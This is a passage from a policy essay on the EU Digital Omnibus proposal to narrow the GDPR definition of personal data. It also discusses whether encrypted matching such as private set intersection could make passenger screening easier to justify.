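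Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supported both changes and argued that the new definition would codify the CJEU's existing approach. There is a decent case for this, since a hospital or university that cannot identify anyone gains certainty from a rule in the law itself and may therefore share more coded data.

The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the changes. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* quotes their view that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". They also said the Commission should not use an implementing act to decide which data fall outside the law. That objection is particularly strong for borders, because the Commission also proposes and helps run the screening systems that would benefit from a narrower definition.

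The Council of the EU sided with the critics. Its working paper deleted the new definition and Article 41a, and proposed a separate Article 29a on pseudonymisation instead. The campaign group EDRi had already welcomed the removal of both in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In October 2026 the member states agreed a negotiating position that keeps the present definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

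The Parliament's negotiators presented a first draft report on 13 July (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*), but the Parliament has not yet agreed on its position. Talks between the institutions can begin only once it has, so the Commission's definition could still return.

Even that would have a limited effect on passenger records, because the Law Enforcement Directive has its own definition of personal data, which a change to the GDPR alone would not alter. Contractors and researchers who handle coded visa or ETIAS files would have more to gain.

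### Whether privacy tools make wider screening easier to justify

Critics worry that these techniques will lead to more screening. A government that wants to check every train passenger against a police list has to show that the interference with their privacy is strictly necessary and proportionate. If the police can read only the matches, the interference seems close to nothing for each passenger. The plan then becomes easier to defend, and a legislature may stop asking whether the check finds anyone.

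In August 2021 Apple announced that it would use a form of private set intersection to compare photos bound for its cloud storage with known images of child abuse. It presented the cryptography as a way to protect the privacy of users who had no such images. Security researchers replied that the same system could search for other material if a government changed the list, and that users could not see the change. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

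A police list that is kept secret raises the same problem, because an airline that can't read the entries won't notice if the police add protesters to a list of terrorists. Ordinary data sharing protects privacy less well but leaves records that a supervisor can inspect, whereas encrypted matching needs an audit system that someone has to design and pay for.

Supporters can reply that the screening already exists, and that refusing to use PSI would not stop airlines from sending full passenger records to the police. For a check against a list, PSI would give the police the same exact matches while revealing much less about everyone else. A court would still have to ask whether the system works, because a measure that achieves nothing is unnecessary however little data it reveals.

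The reply is convincing where encrypted matching replaces an existing transfer, but much less so where it makes a new one possible. Even for an encrypted check of anonymous train passengers against a police list, rail companies would first have to collect names and dates of birth that nobody holds today. To get the benefit without the expansion, a legislature could require authorities to end the old transfer when they introduce PSI, limit the list to named offences and a maximum length, and seek a new law before extending the checks to any other form of transport.
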